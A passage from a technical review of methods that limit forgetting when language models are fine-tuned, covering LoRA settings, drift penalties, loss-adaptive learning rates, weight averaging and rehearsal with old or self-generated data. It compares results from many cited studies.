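| Qwen 14B, clinical guidelines (larger corpus) | not stated | −3.0 |

LoRA's large leads come from the two runs with the lowest ratios. On the code questions, full fine-tuning also used a learning rate five times higher than on the mathematics questions, which could be why it forgot so much. The subject changed along with the learning rate, so these four runs can't show which one was responsible. But Shuttleworth and colleagues changed only the learning rate and saw LoRA go from forgetting less than full fine-tuning to forgetting more. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) contains a similar case. Plain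 LoRA forgot the least of six adapter methods in 9 of 12 settings, but the most in one where the learning rate, tuned for the new task, was unusually high.

The amount of training is a less likely explanation. Four passes through the code questions took about 2,300 steps, and three passes through the larger clinical corpus took about 1,700. LoRA was already behind after roughly 420 steps on the smaller clinical corpus.

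The tests could account for part of the difference. Biderman and colleagues started from a plain pretrained model, which had no instruction following to lose, and used only multiple-choice tests, which wouldn't have detected such a loss. Abonizio and colleagues started from a chat model and trained it on documents. But LoRA also did worse on their entrance exams and medical questions, so IFEval doesn't explain all of the difference.

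Evidence on how rank affects forgetting is mixed. Forgetting increased with rank in Biderman's runs but decreased with rank in Shuttleworth's sequence of tasks. *GAIN* (2026) adapted GPT-2 Large to eight subjects in turn and found almost no pattern. Perplexity rose by 12.2%, 11.7% and 13.3% at ranks 1, 8 and 16. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) likewise found nearly identical forgetting from rank 1 to rank 32 when the tasks had little in common, though this held less exactly on real benchmarks.

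The choice of layers had a clearer effect in *GAIN*. Perplexity rose by 11.7% with rank-8 adapters on one attention matrix per layer and by 21.6% with them on all four. However, Yang and colleagues also restricted adapters to attention and saw no protection, so this restriction does not reliably prevent forgetting.

### Choosing the settings

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, is the best guide to when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The adapters mainly need to be on all layers, especially the feedforward ones, and to have enough trainable parameters for the dataset. Attention-only adapters learned less even with the same number of trainable parameters. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning.

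The second condition allows a rough calculation. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and a network can store about 2 bits in each. Memorising text takes up to about 1 bit per token, so a rank-16 adapter should have room for nearly 100 million tokens. This estimate is probably too high for hard tasks, since Biderman's rank-16 adapters trailed full fine-tuning by 11 points on 73 million tokens of code questions.

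Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under 100 steps. Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest rate that trains stably. Both recommendations are meant to help the model learn the new task, and Thinking Machines didn't measure forgetting. A developer who wants to protect old abilities should treat the tenfold rate as an upper limit, try several lower rates, and keep the lowest one that reaches the required new-task score.

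| Setting | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| Layers | All attention and feedforward matrices |
| Rank | 16, rising towards 256 for code or large datasets |
| α | Twice the rank |
| Learning rate | Several values, from 1 to 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning |
| Batch size | About 32 |
| Passes through the data | One or two, with several checkpoints |

The value of α matters most at high ranks. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed it at 8 for every rank, the adapters reached similar accuracy but had more intruders and forgot more. α and the learning rate both affect the size of each update, so raising one usually means lowering the other. Extra passes over the training data can also increase forgetting. Biderman's rank-256 adapter averaged 65.9% on the old tests after two passes over the code questions, 63.1% after four and 55.2% after eight.

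Newer versions of LoRA are a lower priority. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods and found that plain LoRA often matched or beat the others once each had a suitable learning rate.

### Signs that an adapter is damaging the model

With LoRA, a developer can easily compare the fine-tuned model with the original by running the same prompts with the adapter on and off, without loading a second copy. IFEval and a sample of general text are good places to start. If the loss on general text keeps rising after the new-task score has levelled off, as happened in Shuttleworth's RoBERTa runs, that is a clear warning of forgetting.

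Developers can also adjust the adapter's strength after training by multiplying BA by a number s. If the old abilities recover at s = 0.7 and the new task barely suffers, the adapter was stronger than necessary, and the developer can deploy the weaker version. Doubling the strength shows how close the model is to collapse. In Xie and Alanwar's tests at rank 256, raising s from 1 to 2 increased perplexity on encyclopaedia text from 7.2 to 13.7 for a Llama adapter and from 9.7 to 9,092 for a Mistral one.

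A developer can count intruder dimensions from the weights before and after training, without any test data. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend the count for choosing between adapters that perform equally well on the new task, because the one with fewer intruder dimensions has probably forgotten less. The count is less useful for comparing different base models, and an adapter with no intruder dimensions can still have lost an ability the developer needs.

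## Penalising movement away from the pretrained model

A low-rank adapter restricts the shape of the change to the weights but not its size. To limit the size, a developer can add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × drift

where λ is the penalty's strength. Penalties differ in what they count as drift, which can be a change in the weights, the activations or the outputs. The last two also depend on the inputs on which the developer measures the change, and this choice can matter as much as the formula.

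### Three kinds of drift

The simplest penalty is the squared distance between the current weights θ and the original weights θ₀:

drift = Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Papers call it L2-SP, L2-init or simply L2 regularisation. It needs no old data, but it treats every weight as equally important. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own price:

drift = Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is an estimate of the Fisher information for weight i. It is the squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight, averaged over a sample of old data, so it is large when a small change to the weight would greatly alter the model's predictions on that data.

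An activation penalty compares the two models' internal representations of the same inputs:

drift = (1/N) Σₙ ‖Φ(xₙ; θ) − Φ(xₙ; θ₀)‖²

Here Φ is a list of activations from one or more layers. The method called LDIFS uses several layers.

An output penalty compares predictions, usually by the KL divergence from the reference model. Learning without forgetting (LwF) is an early version that divides the scores of both models by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

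drift = T² KL(p_T‖q_T)

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so changes among the less likely answers count for more. Less-forgetting learning matches the pretrained model's last layer of hidden features instead of its outputs.

Activation and output penalties require running the reference model on every penalised batch. With LoRA, the reference model is the same model with its adapter switched off.

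### Where to measure the drift

The two-weight model from the first section shows how much the inputs matter. Its weights start at (1, 1), the new input is (1, 0) and the old input is (1, 1). Each penalty below has strength 1 and, like the task loss, a factor of one half.

| Penalty | Final weights | New output (target 3) | Old output (correct value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
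| EWC, with F from the old input | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Change in output on the new input | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Change in output on the old input | (3, −1) | 3 | 2 |

EWC does no better than plain distance here, even though it uses the old input. The old output is equally sensitive to both weights, so F is 1 for each and EWC penalises them equally. EWC also penalises each weight separately, so it penalises a rise in one weight and a fall in the other even when the two changes cancel out in the old output.

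The output penalty fails on the new input because it asks for the old answer exactly where the task loss asks for a new one. A language model has the same conflict. Suppose that, in some context, the training data continue with token i a share d(i) of the time and the reference model gives it probability p(i). The usual loss plus λ KL(p‖q) is smallest when

q(i) = [d(i) + λp(i)] / (1 + λ)

If the data always continue with a token to which the reference model gave a probability of 10%, then with λ = 1 the fine-tuned model gives it at most 55%, however long it trains. With λ = 0.1, the limit is about 92%. Applying the same penalty to old inputs doesn't impose such a limit, provided some setting of the weights can both fit the new data and match the reference model on the old inputs. Those inputs can be general text, harmful requests or anything else whose answers should stay the same, and later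 sections report tests of several kinds.

Activation penalties can be an exception, because a model can sometimes learn a new answer without changing its features. In the one-feature example from the section on freezing, full fine-tuning distorted the feature and so gave a wrong output on the unfamiliar input (0, 1). If we penalise changes in the feature on the training input, (1, 0), training still fits the new example exactly, but it does so by raising the output weight to 2 and returning the feature to its original value, which also makes the output on (0, 1) correct. Like freezing, this works only if the original features are good enough for the task.

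### LDIFS

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) introduced the LDIFS penalty in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* and tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on ten classification tasks, computing the penalty only on the new task's images. To measure forgetting, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features for each of the other datasets, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the accuracies.

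The table shows five of the ten tasks. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average change on the other datasets. All three versions trained the output layer first, as in the two-stage recipe of Kumar and colleagues.

| New task (%) | No penalty | Weight distance | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.5 / −8.7 | 96.5 / −2.1 | 97.0 / −0.3 |
| Satellite images | 98.9 / −3.8 | 98.2 / −0.9 | 98.2 / +1.3 |
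| Traffic signs | 98.5 / −0.9 | 95.0 / +1.2 | 97.8 / +1.3 |
| Car models | 85.0 / −0.6 | 83.9 / +0.5 | 85.3 / −0.2 |
| ImageNet | 82.1 / −0.9 | 80.8 / −0.1 | 82.2 / +0.4 |

LDIFS had the best result on the other datasets for eight of the ten tasks, and it usually reduced accuracy on the new task less than the weight penalty did. The weights moved further under LDIFS than under the weight penalty, but the features moved less, which is good evidence that distance between weights is a poor measure of forgetting. The features also stayed close to the originals on datasets that weren't used to compute the penalty, so for these models the new task's images were enough to preserve features on other data.

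When Mukhoti and colleagues penalised only the last layer's features on the satellite task, the model forgot clearly more than when they penalised features from several layers. They also trained a model on house numbers, small photographs and aerial scenes in turn, then tested it on six other datasets. The average change was −4.2 points with LwF, −3.8 with less-forgetting learning and +0.1 with LDIFS.

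These figures show that the information survived in the features, but not that the model could still use it. CLIP normally classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, and fine-tuning the image encoder can make that comparison fail even when a newly trained classifier would still succeed. A chat model's users can't train a new classifier for every question, so the equivalent test for a language model would have to look at its answers. Mukhoti and colleagues left language models to future work.

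### Four penalties on one task

In *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of penalty on a language task. AI agents can look up "skills", short written procedures for jobs such as reading a PDF or controlling a heating system. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 600 million parameters to find the right skills for a task among 34,396. The model turns each task and skill into a vector, called an embedding, and returns the skills nearest to the task. Of the 13,271 training examples, 157 were real and language models wrote the rest.

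The first penalty, an embedding anchor, was the squared distance between the current and original embeddings of the correct skills in each batch. The other three were the distance of the LoRA weights from their initial values, EWC, and a KL penalty on how the model ranked the candidate skills. The table gives the average share of correct skills among the first ten results.

| Version (%) | 21 real tasks | 10 real tasks | 2,414 artificial tasks |
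|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.9 | 85.0 | 53.4 |
| Aggressive LoRA, no penalty | 50.7 | 65.0 | 57.7 |
| Gentle LoRA, embedding anchor | 54.0 | 85.0 | 60.8 |
| Gentle LoRA, distance to initial weights | 54.0 | 85.0 | 60.8 |
| Gentle LoRA, EWC | 54.0 | 85.0 | 60.7 |
| Gentle LoRA, KL | 54.0 | 85.0 | 60.8 |
| Gentle LoRA, no penalty | 53.9 | 85.0 | 61.0 |

The last row, from Murtaza and colleagues' own sweep of the anchor's strength, undermines their conclusion that the penalties prevented forgetting. The gentle settings (a quarter of the aggressive learning rate, rank 8 instead of 16, and adapters on the attention layers only) preserved the old performance without any penalty. At rank 32, where the model did forget, the anchor didn't help. Over three runs, the average on the ten real tasks was 78.3% with it and 81.7% without, a difference well within the noise.

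The real test sets are tiny, so Murtaza and colleagues also ran six general search benchmarks. The penalised models scored close to the original on all six, while the aggressively trained ones did worse, by up to 11 points on financial questions. They didn't report a gentle run without a penalty on these benchmarks, so we can't use the larger tests to separate the two explanations either.

The scores may be identical because the penalties were too weak to have any effect. Both weight penalties average over the trainable parameters instead of summing. If a million weights each move by 0.005, the squared distance is 25 as a sum but 0.000025 as an average. The same λ can therefore give a strong penalty in one implementation and a negligible one in another, so a value copied from a paper is of little use without the exact formula.

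### Adjusting the learning rate to the loss

If gentle settings do much of the work, a developer might limit drift through the learning rate alone. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a schedule called FINCH, which takes small steps while the loss is high and larger ones as it falls:

ηᵢ = min(η_base / √(L̄ᵢ + ε), η_max)

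Here L̄ᵢ is a running average of the training loss, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and η_max caps the rate. Ignoring ε and the cap, the rate is half as high at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 1, and twice as high at a loss of 0.25 as at a loss of 1.

The square root comes from a bound on how much one step can raise the old loss. To first order, the rise is at most the learning rate times the lengths of the old and new gradients. The length of the new gradient is in turn at most a constant times the square root of the new loss, so for small steps

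rise in old loss ≤ C η √L

for some constant C. Setting η proportional to 1/√L keeps this limit the same at every step. The bound replaces the dot product of the two gradients with its largest possible value, so it doesn't use their directions and may be far above the actual damage. Prashant and colleagues present it as a motivation for the schedule, not as proof that the schedule is the best one.

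FINCH was tested on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each fine-tuned separately on facts about invented authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician. The models' earlier abilities were measured with IFEval, MMLU and two tests of common sense. On the invented facts, Qwen scored 83.3% with FINCH and 83.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, but its IFEval score rose by 0.5 points with FINCH and fell by 9.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. Using a low learning rate on an ordinary schedule also limited the average drop on the tests of earlier abilities, to 1.5 points, but the score on the invented facts reached only 65.8%.

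Prashant and colleagues report that FINCH reduced forgetting by 93%. They summed the average change on old tests across the six combinations of model and task, getting −61.9 points for ordinary fine-tuning and −3.9 for FINCH. FINCH's total includes gains in two combinations that offset some of its losses. Counting only the losses gives 5.7 points, a reduction of 91%, so this choice makes little difference. With FINCH, Qwen's MMLU score still fell by 5.1 points after the Galician training, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy less well than before after training on the invented facts.

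The ordinary runs warmed up their learning rate over only the first 5% of steps. FINCH also starts slowly, so a longer warm-up might provide part of its benefit without adding complexity.

### Giving more weight to easy examples

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, change the importance of each training example instead. Their method, FLOW, runs the original model once over the new data, records its loss ℓᵢ on each example, and multiplies that example's training loss by

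wᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/τ)

where τ is the median of the recorded losses. An example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median has a weight of 0.05. The model therefore learns mainly from examples that it already finds fairly easy, and these should require less movement.

The table combines results from Sanyal and colleagues, who trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics, with results from the invented-facts tests of Prashant and colleagues. Each cell gives the new-task score, then the average change on old tests. For the Gemma model, the old tests covered common sense, MMLU and programming.

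| Method (%) | Gemma 2B, mathematics | Qwen 4B, invented facts | Llama 8B, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.4 / −5.9 | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| Weight-distance penalty | 62.9 / −1.7 | 83.5 / −5.4 | 82.8 / −6.4 |
| LoRA | 60.4 / −3.2 | 82.3 / −7.4 | 82.0 / −5.3 |
| FLOW | 62.6 / −0.5 | 77.5 / −8.0 | 76.0 / −12.2 |
| FINCH | not tested | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
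| Original and fine-tuned weights averaged | 53.3 / −0.7 | 82.5 / −15.7 | 80.8 / −20.2 |

On mathematics, FLOW removed most of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On invented facts, the model learned less and FLOW prevented little or none of the forgetting. Facts that are new to the model have a high loss, so FLOW gives the least weight to the examples the model needs to learn from. It suits tasks that improve an existing skill, and it is easy to combine with other protections. Adding it to LoRA on the mathematics data raised the MMLU score from 44.3% to 47.7% and the new-task score from 60.4% to 61.5%.

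The weight-distance penalty works better than one might expect from such a simple method. It reduced forgetting in all three columns and lowered the score on the new task by at most about half a point. Prashant and colleagues fixed its strength at 0.001 instead of tuning it, so these figures may understate how well it can work.

### Averaging the weights after training

A developer can also fine-tune without any protection and then move part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this WiSE-FT. If θ₀ holds the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the final model uses

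θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

In the two-weight model, averaging (1, 1) and (3, 1) equally gives (2, 1), the same point that training with a weight penalty of strength 1 reached. Averaging has the practical advantage that trying another α requires no further training, while trying another λ requires a new run. Scaling a LoRA adapter by a factor s, as described in the previous section, is the same as averaging with α = s.

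Averaging the weights of two deep networks trained from separate random starts usually produces a network far worse than either. But Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high when they averaged the weights of CLIP and its fine-tuned version, whatever the proportions. Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs raised accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% on ImageNet but lowered it from 73.4% to 68.6% on five altered versions, such as sketches and unusual viewpoints. An equal average of the two models' weights scored 86.8% and 76.9%, higher than either model on both measures. No strength they tried for a weight-distance penalty matched the best averages. However, these experiments test the new task on unfamiliar images and don't cover unrelated abilities.

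Weight averaging has also helped robots. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned VLAs on 50 to 100 demonstrations of tasks such as wiping a whiteboard. When tested on real robots in new scenes, the averaged models had a success rate about 40% higher than that of the best earlier fine-tuning methods. Averaging only the language model's weights, while keeping the fine-tuned vision encoder and action module, was often enough.

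The evidence on language models is mixed. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging helped a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model keep a variety of approaches to mathematics problems, so at least one of several attempts was more likely to be correct. In Sanyal's test, the equal average kept the old abilities but lost 10 points on the new task. In Prashant's tests on invented facts, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both the old abilities and the new task. Qwen's IFEval score fell by 37.8 points, four times the loss from fine-tuning alone.

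An average that performs worse than both the pretrained and fine-tuned models suggests that fine-tuning had moved the weights too far for averaging to work well. Prashant and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and kept the checkpoint with the best new-task score, which may have contributed. For an averaged model, this rule favours training that moves the weights further, because averaging undoes half of the movement. On chemistry questions, the same procedure gave Llama the same new-task score as ordinary fine-tuning (55.8%) with about half the forgetting (4.5 points against 9.6). Both language-model comparisons fixed α at 0.5, so neither shows how other values would have performed.

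### Setting the strength

The first run in a sweep should have no penalty but otherwise identical settings. Without it, a developer can easily credit the penalty with an effect that came from a low learning rate, as in the skill-retrieval study. That run also helps set λ, since a reasonable starting value makes λ times its final drift about a tenth of the initial task loss. From there, the developer can change λ by factors of ten until the new-task score clearly drops, then try a few values in between and plot all the results on the frontier described in the section on measurement.

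The developer should choose among these runs by testing the model's old abilities as well as the new task. Mukhoti and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the new task, which worked for LDIFS, but that measure can't detect forgetting. For averaging, trying values of α from 0.25 to 0.75 takes little compute. Yadav and colleagues picked α on one unfamiliar scene and reported results on others, which avoids choosing a value that suits only the test scenes.

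A penalty is too weak if the results match those of a run without it. After the Galician training, Prashant's Llama model lost an average of 8.7 points on old tests with the weight penalty and 8.5 without it, and its new-task score was the same in both runs.

If the penalty is too strong, the training loss levels off well above that of the unpenalised run, and the model does poorly even on examples it has trained on. With a KL penalty on new-task inputs, the model's probabilities for the correct tokens also stall below 1, as in the 55% example. Lowering λ will help, but computing the penalty on old inputs instead may fully remove the conflict between the penalty and the new task.

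In a third pattern, the measured drift is close to zero but the old scores keep falling, because the penalised inputs don't represent the abilities that the model is losing. This is easy to mistake for a weak penalty, but raising λ will mostly slow learning on the new task. The remedy is to add inputs that exercise the declining abilities.

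## Mixing old data into the new training set

Rehearsal, which many papers call replay, mixes data that exercise the model's old abilities into the training set for the new task:

loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on old data

Robot developers use rehearsal when they mix captions and questions about images into robot data. For a language model, the old data can be pretraining text, chat conversations or text written by the model. The second loss can be the usual next-token loss, which treats the old data as more text to learn, or a KL penalty, as in the previous section.

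### How much old data

The two-weight model suggests that a small share of old data can be enough. Suppose a share p of training goes to the old example and the rest to the new one. For any p between 0 and 100%, training ends at (3, −1), where both outputs are right. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error on the old output eventually halves about every 36 steps if p is 50%, and about every 700 steps if p is 1%. A smaller share slows the repair, so whether it is enough depends on how long training lasts.

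At Apple, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect of the share in real language models. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fully fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including court opinions, e-mails and mathematics exercises. The new text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and pretraining data made up between 0 and 5% of the mix. From each of the 1,500 runs, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text from the new domain. They defined forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and found that this formula predicts the final loss L:

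L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of new tokens available, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining data. The other five constants differ between domains. The predictions were off by 0.49% on average.

Forgetting grows with the size of the fine-tuning dataset, D, because a model can train longer on a larger dataset before it overfits, and it drifts further in that time. Rehearsal multiplies the model size, N, by 1 + Bp in the formula, where p is the fraction of pretraining data in the training mix, so it reduces forgetting as much as making the model that many times larger would. For mathematics exercises, B is 9,135, so mixing in 1% pretraining data reduces forgetting as much as using a model 92 times the size.

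The table applies the fitted constants to 30 million new tokens and gives the predicted rise in pretraining loss.

| New domain | 41M parameters, no rehearsal | 41M, 1% rehearsal | 1.27B, no rehearsal | 1.27B, 1% rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Program code | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

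Every figure includes a constant, E, of about 0.05, which no amount of rehearsal removes. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining. Mixing in 1% old data removes nearly all the remaining forgetting in the largest model, which supports their rule of thumb that 1% is enough. It works less well for the smallest model on scientific papers.

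The absolute amount of old text was also small. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens by its best checkpoint. But the text has to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues restricted the pool of old text and repeated it many times in training, the model overfitted to it and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

### Rehearsal can improve the new task

In Apple's runs, rehearsal barely changed the loss on the new domain, and sometimes lowered it when new data was scarce. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that this reduction can be substantial. They pretrained models of 150 million parameters on general web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following examples, keeping total training at 4 billion tokens. They tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for the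 version without rehearsal, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

They report the gain as data efficiency. A value of 1.5 means that ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.5 times as much new data to reach the same loss. With the best share of old data, the value was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. (One figure caption in the paper assigns the 1.87 to mathematics instead.) They tried shares from 25% to 87.5%, far above Apple's 1%. Rehearsal helped most when the new kind of data was absent from pretraining, and stopped helping once pretraining had included three quarters of that data.

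Kotha and Liang then tested Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Mixing general chat data into web-navigation demonstrations raised accuracy on recorded tasks by up to 4.5%, more than mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset did. Mixing general web text into 200 million tokens of Basque raised accuracy on a Basque commonsense test by up to 2%.

They offered two possible reasons. The loss jumps during the first steps of fine-tuning, and rehearsal may reduce the jump or allow more time to recover from it. Rehearsal may also limit overfitting. In a linear model with 400 weights, they showed that a model trained on fewer than 400 noisy new examples can fit the noise so closely that it does worse than a random guess, and that adding old examples reduces this error. They didn't establish which reason applies to language models. They also measured performance only on the new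 task, so their results don't show how much the models forgot.

The main drawback of mixing in old data is the extra compute. If a share ρ of the training data is old, covering the same new data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, which is twice as many at 50% and four times as many at 75%. If old examples replace new ones instead, the model may learn less of the new task. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, within a fixed total of 256 examples, generated rehearsal data reduced both forgetting and the gain on the new task.

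### Where to get the data and which loss to use

Most developers can't rehearse the original pretraining data because few companies release it. Marek and colleagues show that a model can generate a replacement itself. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. To produce rehearsal data, they gave a frozen copy a start-of-document marker and let it continue, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities.

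Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the mathematics well but made it forget much of the earlier text. Adding a KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and it worked about as well on the model's own samples as on real pretraining text. Using the next-token loss instead was only slightly worse. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning. In other cases LoRA forgot more because its learning rate was too high, but here all methods used the same low rate. However, the experiment covered only one small model, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate to learn well.

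The choice of loss matters more when the old data comes from somewhere else. At each position in a text, the model gives token i a score and turns the scores into probabilities q(i). The gradients with respect to that score are

next-token loss: q(i) − t(i)

KL penalty: q(i) − p(i)

where t(i) is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others, and p(i) is the reference model's probability. At the start of fine-tuning q equals p, so the KL gradient is zero and appears only as the model drifts. The next-token gradient is active from the first step. On the model's own samples t averages out to p, so the two losses have the same gradient on average and the next-token version is merely noisier. On other people's text, t averages out to the habits of that text. If the reference model would write "colour" 70% of the time and the substitute text has "color" 90% of the time, the next-token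 loss teaches the model to switch spelling, while the KL penalty keeps the 70%.

Marek and colleagues tested this on a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Chat models are awkward to sample from because they are usually trained to answer requests but not to write them. The researchers gave the model only the marker that opens every text, and it produced passages much like pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They also used text from the pretraining set of another model, OLMo 3, in place of Llama's unreleased pretraining data.

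With the KL penalty, either source almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. But the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no rehearsal when used with the next-token loss. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model then had to learn another new kind of text besides Verilog.

### Small LoRA runs on chat models

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues at IBM had better results with substitute text in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025). They fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 chat models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. They used LoRA at rank 32 on some of the attention matrices, so the trainable weights were less than half a percent of each model.

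Even in these small runs, the average score on six general tests, including IFEval, MMLU and programming, fell by 9.3 points for the smallest model and 20.9 for the largest. After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter model had before any fine-tuning.

The method combines a KL penalty with next-token training on passages from an open collection of web pages. Each table cell shows the average drop on the general tests, then the average gain on the new task, measured by how close the answers are in meaning to the reference answers.

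| Web passages per training example | No KL penalty | KL strength 0.001 | KL strength 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 |
| 1 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 2.8 / 2.6 | −0.1 / 1.5 |
| 7 | 4.9 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 |

With one web passage per example and the weaker penalty, the models forgot less than a fifth as much and learned the new task just as well, so the protection doesn't come simply from slower learning. The stronger penalty removed the remaining forgetting but also much of the gain on the new task. Using seven passages per example instead of one took four times the compute and protected the models only slightly better.

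Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate in early runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, so a lower rate might have prevented some of the forgetting. Using the same rate for every size could also explain why their larger models forgot more, while Apple's larger models forgot less.

The web text helped in these runs even with the next-token loss, which had backfired on Verilog. This may be because there was more damage to prevent. Learning an unfamiliar style of text probably does a model some harm, but that harm matters less when narrow training would otherwise lower its score by 15 points. The KL penalty is safer for text that the model didn't write. Riemer and colleagues also tried samples from the model itself and found them too similar to one another to help much, so it helps to read some of the generated rehearsal data before training on it.

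### High learning rates and full models

A low learning rate reduces forgetting but makes training take longer. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then Spanish. Once the learning rate was low, halving it roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given Spanish loss, and each further halving did less to preserve the models' English.

Rehearsal largely removes this trade-off. When a large step on new data worsens predictions on the old data, the second term of the loss rises, and the next gradient step counteracts the damage. Marek and colleagues could therefore train at a high learning rate, reach the same Spanish loss in much less time and still forget little English.

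Rehearsal can't add capacity to a model that is already full. Estimates of capacity usually range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters holds at most about 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained one model of this size on about 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second was close to full and could learn Spanish only by losing English. The strength of the KL penalty only determined how much of each language it kept. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models never reached the target Spanish loss, even after 100 passes through the data.

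This matters because developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to reduce the compute needed to run them. If such a model still forgets with well-chosen rehearsal data, using a larger model will probably help more than strengthening the penalty.

### Why 1% doesn't settle the question for instruction following

The Apple models that Bethune and colleagues tested had never learned to follow instructions, so the experiments couldn't show whether that ability survives fine-tuning. They measured loss on web text, which rarely contains requests such as one for exactly three bullet points in lower case. A chat model could therefore keep a low loss on web text and still stop following its users' instructions.

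*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) tested instruction following directly. The researchers fully fine-tuned three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about recent biomedical articles or technical documents on energy. In the versions with rehearsal, half of the sequences in every batch were old data, so these versions differ mainly in which old data they used. The table shows averages across the three models and two subjects.

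| What the model rehearsed | IFEval (change in points) | MMLU (change in points) | Average fall on five general tests | Gain on questions about the new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | −0.4 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Its own text, written without a prompt (KL) | −14.2 | −0.8 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Other authors' answers to general instructions (next-token) | −7.4 | −5.3 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Its own answers to the same instructions (next-token) | −4.0 | −0.9 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
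| Its own answers to the same instructions (KL) | −2.6 | −1.3 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The second row uses the sampling method that Marek and colleagues applied to Llama. It has the same number of tokens and the same loss as the last row, but IFEval fell by 14 points instead of 3. If IFEval can fall that far when the wrong text makes up 50% of the mix, no percentage can be safe for every kind of old data.

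Answer length helps explain the difference. The new training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and after fine-tuning without rehearsal the models' typical IFEval reply shrank from 190 words to 20. One model wrote a single sentence when asked for a letter to a friend. Text written without a prompt contains no replies to users, so rehearsing it does little to directly constrain how the model replies. Rehearsing the models' own answers to instructions kept replies at 85% of their original length.

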